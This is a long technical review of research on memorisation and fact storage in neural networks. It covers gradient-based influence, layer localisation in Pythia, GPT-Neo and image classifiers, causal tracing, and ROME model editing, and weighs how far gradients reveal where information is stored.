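The 2026 memorisation study reports each layer's contribution to alignment, which is the layer's dot product divided by the lengths of the two whole-network vectors. These contributions add up to the whole network's alignment, but they also depend on the size of the layer's part of each vector. Layer 2's update points in exactly the wrong direction, yet its contribution is only −0.22 because its share of both vectors is modest. A layer with large gradients can contribute a lot even if its own cosine is mediocre.

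### When an example helps and then harms

The sign of an example's influence can change during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured influence at many checkpoints by repeatedly nudging the weights and recording the losses on two examples. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, extra training on one example should help with the other. The method avoids inverting the curvature matrix, so it works at checkpoints where training is far from finished. It gives one number for the whole model rather than one for each layer.

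The first experiment used a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things. Such networks learn broad distinctions before finer ones, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, training on the dog example improved its predictions for sparrows, because both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog example made those predictions worse.

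Lee and colleagues checked the timing by removing the dog example for only 100 passes through the data. Its removal hurt the predictions for cats most around pass 3,000 and improved them most around pass 6,000. A score that adds up effects over all of training, such as TracIn's, could be near zero for such a pair even though the example mattered at both stages.

Larger networks showed similar changes. In a Pythia language model with 14 million weights, training on either opening or closing brackets improved predictions of the other very early in training and worsened them later. The model also learned to continue repeated patterns, predicting B after A if "A B" had appeared earlier. Influence between tokens in such patterns began to strengthen at about step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined.

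In a separate model with 3 million parameters, Lee and colleagues gave these repeated tokens four times their normal weight in the loss for 500 steps at a time. When the extra weight began at step 4,000 or 5,000, the model developed attention heads for the task sooner, as early as around step 5,000 instead of 7,000. When it began near the start of training, these heads formed late or didn't form properly. Each run used the same kind of data and extra weight, so the difference came from the timing.

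The layers that matter can also change during training. Eichin and colleagues found that in EuroLLM, changes to the MLP blocks reduced the loss most at first, but the attention layers became more important after about step 60,000. They also studied a small transformer learning to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113). It memorised the training examples by step 800 but didn't get all the test examples right until step 1,939. Its output layer had the most influence during memorisation. The influence of the middle layers peaked next, and the embeddings became important last.

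They tested this account by copying the finished model's attention layer and first MLP matrix into a new network with otherwise random weights. That network learned to solve new examples within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. This result is better evidence of the middle layers' role than the influence scores alone, because it shows what those layers can do in another network.

### Memorised passages in the Pythia models

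In their 2026 memorisation study, Eichin and colleagues applied the three-factor split to six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. These models are small by current standards, but their training data and many of their checkpoints are public. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the finished model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. For each model, they compared four groups of 32 passages, filtering out code and repetitive text. The table shows results for the model with a billion weights.

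| Group | Occurrences in the training data | Memorised | Self-alignment | Alignment with other training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | more than 5 | yes | 0.3 to 0.4 | negative from step 256 |
| Recollected | up to 5 | yes | about 0.25 | near zero |
| Duplicated control | more than 5 | no | about 0.18 | near zero |
| Control | up to 5 | no | about 0.18 | near zero |

Self-alignment is how closely a passage's gradient aligns with the update that the passage itself produces. The figures describe most of training after the first few hundred steps, except the 0.18 for the controls, which describes the later part of training.

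At each of 33 checkpoints, the researchers simulated one update on 1,024 other sequences with the chosen passages added. The results therefore show the effect a passage would have had if the model had trained on it at that checkpoint, rather than the effect of its real appearances in the training data.

Pythia's public checkpoints also lack the optimiser's running averages. Eichin and colleagues left out the momentum term and estimated v from the gradients of 256 other sequences. Their formula for v corrects for a single sequence's gradient being much noisier than a full batch's. They calculate that the resulting error in the updates is about 4% if the noise is normally distributed. The missing momentum is harder to dismiss because in EuroLLM, where the optimiser's state was available, the influence of momentum kept changing sign from one checkpoint to the next.

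Memorisation began early in training. The average loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected passages did so by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, almost double the rate for the controls.

Eichin and colleagues interpret high self-alignment as a tendency to move towards a memorised solution, but self-alignment depends partly on how a passage's gradient is distributed over weights with large and small v. Under plain gradient descent with tiny steps, it would be 1 for every passage, because the update would point along the passage's own gradient. It can be lower here because the gradient changes during the step and because Adam divides each weight's gradient by its own √v. For example, if the gradient is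 (1, 1) and √v is (1, 10), the update is proportional to (1, 0.1), and its cosine with the gradient is 0.77.

Recited passages had the highest sensitivity of the four groups but the smallest updates. This suggests that their gradients fall mainly on weights that other data also use heavily. Those weights have a large v, so Adam shrinks their updates. This would also fit the last column of the table, where updates from other training data kept raising the loss on recited passages. Eichin and colleagues think this is why these passages needed so many repetitions. Recollected passages were mostly unaffected, so a few appearances were enough.

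However, the groups were defined by the end result. A rare passage that later updates had overwritten would be in the control group, so the recollected group contains only passages that weren't overwritten. The controls also had near-zero alignment, so freedom from interference isn't sufficient for memorisation. Recollected passages differ from the controls mainly in their self-alignment.

Eichin and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could use these measures to tell memorised passages from others. At step 10,000, it classified 84.4% of passages correctly using the loss alone, 75.0% using the new measures alone and 90.6% using both. Adding the new measures to the loss therefore corrected a net eight of the 128 passages, and some of that gain could be due to chance. For the largest model, adding them raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%, or by 14 passages. Half of the passages in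 this test were memorised. That proportion is far lower in ordinary training data, where the same classifier would raise many more false alarms.

### Lower layers, embeddings and attention heads

Memorised passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers throughout training, and these layers also contributed most to self-alignment. The sensitivity alone is weak evidence, because Pre-LN models like Pythia tend to have larger gradients near the input for any text. Comparing memorised passages with the controls is more informative. The MLP blocks contributed about twice as much to self-alignment for memorised passages as for controls, and the query, key and value matrices also contributed much more.

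Forgetting was also concentrated near the input. Other training data conflicted with recited passages mainly in layers 0 to 3, especially late in training, and weight decay worked against the passages in the same layers. Both effects were weaker in larger models, which may help explain why larger models forget less of what they memorise.

Eichin and colleagues then tried to remove the memorised text from the finished models. They ranked weights by how much each had reduced the loss on the 64 memorised passages in the simulated updates, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. Their first attempt included the input embeddings, which had the largest updates of any part of the model and dominated the ranking. This attempt failed because, as they removed more weights, predictions for the control passages broke down at the same rate as those for the memorised text. They concluded that the large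 embedding updates were a by-product of training and not part of how the model recalls the passages.

This result suggests that influence scores, like distances, can be misleading. The ranking combined each weight's movement with the gradient of the loss and still selected the wrong weights. One reason may be that every text containing a token uses the same embedding for it, so deleting that embedding does damage on all of them.

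The estimate of v may have made the problem worse. If a token in a memorised passage didn't occur in any of the 256 sequences, the formula gives v = 0 for its entire embedding row. The calculation then divides the row's gradient by Adam's constant alone, 0.00000001, which makes the simulated update enormous. During real training, v would include gradients from about 20 recent batches of two million tokens each, so most rare tokens would have appeared. In EuroLLM, the embeddings had little influence, although that calculation used the loss on new text.

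With the embeddings excluded, zeroing 0.02% of the remaining weights in the billion-weight model removed nearly all the memorised text when the scores came from the first 2,000 steps. With scores from later checkpoints, zeroing 0.002%, or about 16,000 weights, was enough. The smaller deletions raised the loss on control passages by less than 0.1. But the ranking pooled all 64 passages, so the experiment doesn't show that engineers could remove one passage and leave the others intact.

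Most of the deleted weights were in attention layers, even though the MLP blocks contributed most to self-alignment. These results are compatible because the ranking selects the individual weights with the strongest effects, while an MLP block's total can come from many weights that each contribute a little.

The updates from different memorised passages also aligned with each other, mainly in the lower attention layers during the first 20,000 steps. This suggested that the passages relied on some of the same components, so Eichin and colleagues tried deleting whole attention heads. Zeroing one head in the bottom layer of the billion-weight model left it able to reproduce only six of the memorised passages and raised the control loss by about 0.25. Stoehr and colleagues had earlier suppressed memorised paragraphs in a small GPT-Neo model by fine-tuning a single head. In Pythia models with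 1.4 billion weights or more, the same search found no single head with this effect.

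## Where memorised examples leave their mark

Eichin and colleagues found that memorised passages differed most from controls in the lower layers of the Pythia models. An earlier study of a smaller language model found something similar. However, earlier research on image classifiers had placed memorisation near the output, and later work on both image classifiers and language models found it spread over many layers. The studies differed in their data, in what they counted as memorised and in how they tested layers, and any of these differences could explain why they disagree.

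### Gradients of memorised paragraphs in GPT-Neo

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text and code. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 13,450 paragraphs from the Pile and had it generate the next 50, always taking the most probable token. The model reproduced all 50 tokens for 442 paragraphs, which the researchers called memorised. It made its first mistake within 11 tokens for 12,422 others, which formed the non-memorised group.

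They then computed the gradient of the loss on the last 50 tokens of each paragraph. They divided each layer into 50 components: four matrices for each of the 12 attention heads, plus the two MLP matrices. A component's score was the largest absolute gradient among its weights. They compared the average scores for 50 memorised and 50 non-memorised paragraphs.

The paper describes the result inconsistently. According to the abstract, memorised paragraphs have larger gradients in the lower layers than non-memorised ones, but according to the main figure's caption, their absolute gradients there are smaller. The main text and a supplementary figure suggest a way to reconcile the two. Non-memorised paragraphs have larger gradients overall, as expected, because the model predicts them less well. But the gradients of memorised paragraphs are concentrated more in the lower layers, and those of non-memorised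 paragraphs in the higher ones.

Suppose a memorised paragraph has a gradient score of 3 in the lower half of the network and 1 in the upper half, while a non-memorised one has scores of 4 and 6. The memorised paragraph has the smaller gradient in both halves, but 75% of its total is in the lower half, compared with 40% for the other. Memorised text therefore has "more gradient in lower layers" only as a share of its total.

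The pattern doesn't depend on using the largest entry. When absolute gradients are summed over whole attention and MLP blocks, as in the supplementary figure, gradients for memorised text are also weighted towards the lower layers. Partly memorised paragraphs show a smooth shift between the two patterns.

The memorised and non-memorised paragraphs also differ in other ways. The model predicts the memorised ones much better, and the little loss that remains may come from different kinds of token. The memorised group contains a lot of code and website boilerplate too. Controls matched for loss and type of text would make the comparison fairer.

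### Tuning a thousandth of the weights

Stoehr and colleagues next looked for weights that matter for memorised text but not for other text. They used a contrastive objective, which training tries to make as small as possible:

C(θ) = −L(memorised paragraph; θ) + D(θ, θ₀)

L is the loss, so the first term rewards the model for predicting the memorised paragraph badly. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on a batch of non-memorised paragraphs have moved from those of the original model, whose weights are θ₀. It is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

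The gradients of this objective highlighted much the same components as the gradients of the memorised paragraphs alone. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the two gradients differ only in sign at the original weights. D is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero, which leaves only the gradient of C, and that is the memorised paragraph's gradient with the sign reversed. D has an effect only after the weights have started to move.

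For the main test, the researchers tuned only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients (about 85,000), taking ten steps with Adam. This made the model forget the memorised paragraphs at least as well as tuning every weight did, with less damage to its continuations of other paragraphs. Tuning a random 0.1% of the weights didn't work at all.

The limited damage to other text is better evidence than the failure of the random weights. Adam's first steps are about equally large for every weight, so the weights with the largest gradients were bound to have a larger effect than random ones. Nothing in the selection guaranteed that damage to other text would be limited. Neither result shows that the paragraphs are stored in the high-gradient weights, and the test didn't compare layers.

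Replacing a memorised continuation with a different one was harder than just suppressing it. Again, tuning the selected 0.1% of weights worked about as well as tuning all of them.

### A head that attends to rare words

The value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1, the second layer from the bottom, stood out in both sets of gradients. Stoehr and colleagues measured how strongly this head attended to each token of the prompt when the model wrote its first new token. They then ranked the tokens in each paragraph by how common they were in the whole collection. The head's attention had a correlation of −0.97 with this ranking, so it attended mostly to the rarest tokens, such as "Washington" and "Subscribe".

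Rare words also mattered when Stoehr and colleagues altered the prompt. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" with a random token reduced the number of matching tokens from 50 to 5, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation. They suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which attention heads pass information about the sequence to the MLP blocks, which store the memories. In its simplified model, each head takes a weighted average of the tokens so far, and an associative memory uses these averages to find matching sequences and predict the next token. If real models work this way, a large gradient on an attention head could reflect how the model finds a passage rather than where it stores the words.

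Stoehr and colleagues also tried activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see which ones change the output. This pointed to different components than the gradients did, even though the model and the paragraphs were the same.

### Mislabelled images and the last layers

Studies of image classifiers usually make the network memorise examples by giving some training images random, wrong labels. The network can't infer these labels from what other images of the same object have in common, so it has to memorise them.

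Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, trained several classifiers on data that included mislabelled images, for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Their main example was VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At each layer, they measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes using the layer's activations. The early layers grouped the mislabelled images with images of the same kind of object. The network abruptly regrouped them by their wrong labels only in the last few layers.

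These are measurements of activations, so the researchers also tested the weights, using a method called layer rewinding. They reset one layer of the fully trained network to its weights from an earlier epoch and left the other layers unchanged. Rewinding the last convolutional layer restored accuracy on new images to more than 90% of the best level reached during training, even though three layers above it kept their final weights. The early layers' weights took longer to settle than the later layers' weights, although other studies had found that the early layers' activations settle first.

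Small gradients in the early layers couldn't explain the result, because the gradients there stayed large until well after the network had memorised the labels. Stephenson and colleagues instead explained why memorisation comes late in training. For a weight in the last layer that connects feature j to class c, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is

−average of y_c (a_j − ā_j)

where y_c is 1 for images labelled c and 0 for the rest, a_j is the activation of feature j on the image, and ā_j is its average over all images. Correctly labelled images of a class tend to share features, so their contributions add up. Random labels have no relation to the features, so the contributions of mislabelled images cancel. At the start of training, the gradient of the whole mislabelled group is therefore close to zero even if each image has a sizeable gradient of its own.

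### Scattered neurons

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) challenged the late-layer account with three methods. They trained two residual networks and a vision transformer for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 and two sets of digit images. In most experiments, 10% of the labels were wrong.

The first method, gradient accounting, compares the combined gradient of the mislabelled images with that of the correctly labelled ones, layer by layer. The mislabelled images made up a tenth of the data, but their combined gradient had about the same norm as that of the correctly labelled images, and no layer stood out. In the smaller residual network on CIFAR-10, the two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine below −0.75 in every layer for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels.

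Maini and colleagues take this to mean that mislabelled images strongly influence every layer and work against the others. But part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. The two groups' gradients add up to the total gradient, which was much smaller than either, so they must have similar lengths and nearly opposite directions. Gradient accounting would therefore give much the same result in any layer where the two gradients nearly cancel, whether or not that layer held any memorised labels.

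For their second method, layer rewinding, Maini and colleagues measured accuracy on the mislabelled training images instead of on new ones. Until epoch 30, the networks gave fewer than 20% of these images their assigned wrong label. Yet rewinding a single layer of the finished network to a point before epoch 30 often left accuracy on these images intact, and this was true of the final layers. The layers that did matter varied. In the larger residual network, the third group of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on handwritten digits. The same layers also tended to matter for correctly labelled images, so rewinding them may simply have damaged the network as a whole.

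The third method, retraining, partly avoids this problem. The researchers reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the rest and trained the layer for up to 20 epochs on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. Since the reset layer was not retrained on those images, the other layers must have held enough information to produce the wrong labels.

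Retraining can show that a layer isn't needed, but it can't show that a layer is needed. As one layer of the digit classifier was retrained, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% and then fell below 10%. Training first gave the layer weights that worked with the memorised information, then changed them to weights that didn't.

Maini and colleagues then tested individual neurons (whole channels in convolutional layers). For each image, they switched off the neuron that their gradient-based search ranked as most important, and repeated this until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The neurons were scattered over many layers, with a similar distribution for both groups. The difference between the two averages may partly reflect confidence, since a prediction that conflicts with most of what the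 network has learned is probably easier to change.

They also designed a training method, example-tied dropout, that forces memorisation into chosen neurons. Some neurons in each layer are always active, while each image has a few others that are active only when the network trains on that image. After training, they switched off all the image-specific neurons. Accuracy on mislabelled images here means how often the network gave the wrong label it had learned.

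| Dataset | Mislabelled training images | Other training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Many of the correctly labelled images the network now got wrong were ambiguous or unusual, and it had probably memorised them too. The experiment shows that training can confine memorisation to a small set of neurons in every layer, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily do this.

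The two rewinding results are hard to reconcile fully. Stephenson and colleagues trained for 20 times as long as Maini and colleagues, and in their main example they changed half of the labels instead of a tenth. VGG-16 also lacks the skip connections of the networks Maini and colleagues tested, so all the information must pass through its last convolutional layer. Rewinding that layer could block the wrong labels even if earlier layers helped to produce them.

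### Wrong labels in text classification

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, applied the image researchers' approach to language. They fine-tuned four 12-layer models, including GPT-Neo 125M, on 12 classification tasks with 15% of the labels changed. They located memorisation with four methods:

- retraining layers on correctly labelled texts only;
- swapping layers with those of a twin model trained on the original labels;
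- measuring the gradient for forgetting the wrong labels;
- training a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from a layer's activations whether a text was mislabelled.

They first tested these methods on models where they knew which layers had memorised the wrong labels. Training on a wrongly labelled task could change only two of the 12 layers, while training on a second, correctly labelled task could change all of them. Swapping and retraining identified the right layers almost every time. For gradients and probes, the top-ranked layer was correct just over 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

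The gradient results depended heavily on the norm and the model. The table shows how often the highest-scoring layers were the right ones on two tasks that Dankers and Titov used to choose their method. The corrections subtract the gradient for correctly labelled texts and divide by the gradient norm in a model whose layers hadn't been fine-tuned.

| Gradient score for each layer | Pythia | GPT-Neo | BERT | OPT |
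|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 8% | 25% | 50% | 17% |
| Euclidean norm, corrected | 0% | 25% | 58% | 50% |
| Sum of absolute values | 8% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Sum of absolute values, corrected | 8% | 75% | 75% | 58% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because each model was tested with only two tasks and three placements of the wrong labels. But the uncorrected Euclidean norm, the most common way to draw a depth profile, did little or no better than guessing in three of the four models, and no version worked in Pythia. Dankers and Titov advise against relying on gradients alone. They didn't test the largest absolute gradient, the score that Stoehr and colleagues used on GPT-Neo.

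When all the layers could learn the wrong labels, no single layer held them. For most combinations of model and task, replacing any one layer undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, undoing all of it required replacing seven to ten layers. Damage to the network can't explain these results, because swapping twin layers caused an average error of only 0.3% on the other texts.

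The early layers generally mattered more than the late ones. To see why, Dankers and Titov drew a line between the centres of two classes in each layer's activations and measured where the mislabelled texts fell along it. The texts moved gradually from their true class towards the wrong one, starting in the first layers. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped them from crossing to the wrong class, but replacing the top six often did not, because the texts had already crossed by then.

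The crossing came in an early layer when the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in a later layer when it had to sort texts by topic. Across tasks and models, a later crossing went with better labelling of texts the model hadn't trained on (a correlation of 0.75). One possible reason is that useful shared features keep moving a mislabelled text towards its true class through more layers. In a 24-layer model, the middle layers mattered most, so the early-layer result may not apply to deeper networks.

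### Guessed and recalled passages

A model can reproduce a training passage without having memorised it. For example, most models given the numbers 1 to 30 will continue with 31. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) argue that such cases explain much of the disagreement about language models.

The researchers studied Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion weights and passages of 64 tokens, counting a passage as memorised if the model completed the second half exactly. They trained small image-recognition networks to sort passages by the pattern of attention between their tokens, and tried 54 sets of categories. The best set had three: non-memorised passages, passages the model could largely guess from the prompt, and passages it had to recall. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms. The lowest F1 score for any category was 89.0%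 with this set, compared with 64.7% for an earlier scheme that separated frequent from rare passages.

Dentan and colleagues then traced which layers' attention patterns the networks relied on. For guessed passages in the largest model, the lower layers mattered most, peaking at layer 6 of 36. For recalled passages, the final layers mattered most, mainly through attention between neighbouring tokens. For non-memorised passages, the middle layers mattered most. They also found that 54% of the samples from Stoehr and colleagues were code, whose strict syntax makes it easier to guess. They conclude that the lower-layer result applies mainly to guessed text.

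Eichin and colleagues' Pythia results count against this explanation. The researchers filtered out code and repetitive passages, yet the lower layers were still the most involved. Some remaining passages may have been easy to guess for other reasons, but the filter should have weakened the lower-layer pattern if guessing were its main cause.

The two studies also measured different things. Dentan and colleagues found which layers' attention patterns help to distinguish the categories, but this finding does not cover the MLP blocks. A distinctive pattern in the last layers could also result from recalling a passage rather than cause the recall. The researchers recognise that their method is indirect and suggest testing it by disabling attention separately for guessed and recalled passages.

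Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, give stronger evidence that "memorised" text is only partly memorised. They continued training Pythia models with new passages inserted at known intervals, and trained matching control models without them. They then replaced the activations for one prompt token at one layer with activations from unrelated text. Only some of the memorised tokens changed. The others didn't depend on any single part of the prompt and seemed to come from the model's ordinary ability to predict text. A gradient summed over all the tokens in a passage therefore combines contributions from tokens the model had to memorise and tokens it could have predicted anyway.

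### Disabling attention in the upper layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, reached the opposite conclusion about depth by disabling attention in one block at a time. They made every token in the block attend only to itself and left the MLP and normalisation intact. They tested GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights on about 15,000 memorised passages per family. Disabling attention in an upper block could stop the model from reproducing passages word for word while leaving its scores on general tests largely intact, but doing so in a lower block also damaged general ability.

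The paper concludes that attention in the deeper blocks is mainly responsible for memorisation. However, the test can't rule out the lower blocks, because damage there affects everything the model does. As the paper's own mathematical analysis shows, a change in a lower block passes through more blocks above it and can grow on the way.

Exact reproduction is also much easier to disrupt than performance on a general test. If disabling a block left each token with a 98% chance of being right, only 36% of 50-token continuations would be entirely correct. Eichin and colleagues found that 10% to 20% of the passages an earlier study had listed as memorised failed the exact-match test on their system, probably because of tiny numerical differences. An intervention that only disturbs the final choice of words could therefore appear to remove a memory.

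*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) applied the model's output head to each layer's activations to see which token the model favoured there. For both memorised and non-memorised text, the probability of the correct token rose slowly at first, then jumped in the later layers. Memorised tokens kept an advantage in those layers, often of more than 0.5. The paper suggests that early layers prepare the recall and later layers turn it into words. This is still a hypothesis, but it would fit both the gradient results and those of Menta and colleagues.

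### Data, definitions or tests?

Whether the data are images or text explains little by itself about where in a network memorisation occurs. Maini and colleagues, working with images, and Dankers and Titov, working with text, both used wrong labels and layer retraining, and both found memorisation spread over many layers. The depth of memorisation also varied between text tasks in the same model.

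Differences in what studies mean by memorisation probably matter more. A wrong label is a single output that conflicts with what the network has learned from similar examples, while a memorised passage is a long series of outputs, many of which ordinary language modelling already makes likely. There is little reason to expect the two to affect the same layers. But this can't explain why studies of exact reproduction disagree with each other, including the one in which Grosse and colleagues found that influence on famous quotes was concentrated in the upper layers.

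The choice of test has the clearest effect on where memorisation appears, because results changed with the test even when the model and data stayed the same. In Dankers and Titov's experiments, probes located memorisation in deeper layers than layer swapping did. In GPT-Neo, activation patching and gradients identified different components.

A more decisive experiment could combine two of these designs. Huang and colleagues' method produces twin models that differ only in whether they trained on certain passages. Researchers could insert both easy-to-guess and hard-to-guess passages, swap layers between the twins, as Dankers and Titov did, and compare the results with each passage's gradient profile. If swapping the lower layers removed only the easy-to-guess passages, that would strongly support Dentan and colleagues' explanation. If both kinds of passage depended on the same layers, the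 difference between tests would be the more likely explanation.

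## Whether the layer that changes is the layer that stores a fact

Most of the results count against inferring that a fact is stored, or soon will be, in the layer where its gradient is largest. If the gradient for "The capital of Velmora is Tarsk" is largest at layer 20, for example, the fact may still be stored elsewhere. Single facts are easier to test than memorised passages because an experimenter can replace one short answer with another and see what else changes.

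### Why the inference can fail

The layer with the largest gradient may not be the one that stores a fact, because a gradient shows where a small change would lower the loss now, while storage depends on changes that training has already made. For example, a network might be trained to answer "Tarsk" to a prompt about Velmora. Its two layers both read the prompt and add their outputs, much as transformer blocks add to the residual stream. Layer 1 receives the number 1 and layer 2 the number 2, so with weights w₁ and w₂ the score for "Tarsk" is w₁ + 2w₂. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is half the squared difference between the score and its target of 2. If layer 2 is frozen during training, the network might reach w₁ = 1.9 and w₂ = 0. The gradients are then −0.1 for layer 1 and −0.2 for layer 2. Layer 2 has the larger gradient, although everything the network has learned about Velmora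 is in layer 1.

If gradient descent could have updated both layers, layer 2 would have ended up supplying 80% of the score, and the inference would have been roughly right. But layer 2's gradient would still have been twice layer 1's, so we can't tell the two cases apart by their gradients.

A fully learned fact also has almost no gradient. As the probability of the correct token rises from 1% to 99%, the gradient shrinks roughly a hundredfold in every layer, and what remains shows how to gain the last percentage point. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of how models choose German articles, used gradients for wrong articles because predictions were often so confident that the gradients for the correct article were close to zero. The gradients for wrong articles are larger, but they show where a change would teach the model a wrong answer, which may not be where it stores the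 right one.

Changes in different layers may have the same effect. In the two-layer network, raising w₁ by 0.1 has exactly the same effect on the score as raising w₂ by 0.05. Evidence that one layer could store a fact therefore doesn't rule out that another layer could too.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

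1. Run the model normally and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved activation at one token and layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs measures how much the restored activation matters.

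In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the last token of the subject brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

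Meng and colleagues then restored activations while holding the MLP blocks at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but the effect of restoring higher layers depended little on the MLP blocks. Holding attention fixed instead produced no such pattern. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall a subject's properties at its last token, and that attention in the upper layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt.

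Tracing locates activations, though, and the activation at layer 15 contains contributions from every layer below it. Restoring an activation can also help even if it doesn't contain the fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a model that had learned facts about countries from plain statements but failed to produce them in a list. At most of the seven layers tested, copying in the activation from the end of the corresponding statement restored recall to about 95%. An activation from a statement about a different fact worked about as well, and in a further test even one from "The weather today is" worked. Random activations of the same size had no effect. The copied activation seems to have made the model complete a statement, while the fact came from elsewhere.

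### Writing a fact into one layer

To test whether the MLP blocks store facts, Meng and colleagues changed the weights. Their method, rank-one model editing or ROME, treats the second matrix of an MLP block as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key k is the matrix's input at the subject's last token, averaged over texts with random openings. The value v is an output that makes the model give the new answer without changing what it predicts after "The Space Needle is a". ROME finds v by optimisation, then replaces the matrix W with

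Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C describes the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and including its inverse keeps other memories largely undisturbed. The change is a single outer product, like one token's contribution to a gradient.

After each of 7,500 edits that inserted a false fact from the CounterFact dataset, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one. It also did so for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer with Adam also made the new answer more probable after every edit, but the correct answer for similar subjects was then more probable only 40.4% of the time.

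Edits carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the middle MLP blocks store facts. But they also conjectured that any one of these blocks could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 shows only that the layer can store the fact, which may have been stored elsewhere before the edit.

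The edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change its answer about Seattle's famous landmark, so correcting both takes two edits. The model may not store in one place what a person would call one fact.

Edits are also not fully independent of experiments that copy activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves that if changing an MLP block's activations along one direction switches the answer, then some rank-one weight edit has the same effect on that block's output. A successful edit may therefore add less evidence than it seems to.

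### Tracing results and edit success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing predicts where an edit will work for each fact. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each one separately at nine layers. Many of the facts had their strongest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that existing methods edited.

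At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, this correlation should be positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably comes from failures at the last layer, and tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with paraphrased prompts, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL and editing methods whose success varied more.

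Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the editing task that are closer to tracing, such as erasing the old answer or strengthening it. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject, which is nearly what tracing itself does. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer did. They suggest that many layers could store a fact although only some do, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others add to the residual stream.

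Meng and colleagues had compared averages over facts, and averages can agree even if tracing doesn't predict which layer suits a particular fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares layers in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Causal tracing, gradient-based attribution and disabling MLP blocks all identified similar layers. The correlation between the tracing profile and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded. Even the average tracing profile therefore doesn't reliably predict where edits work.

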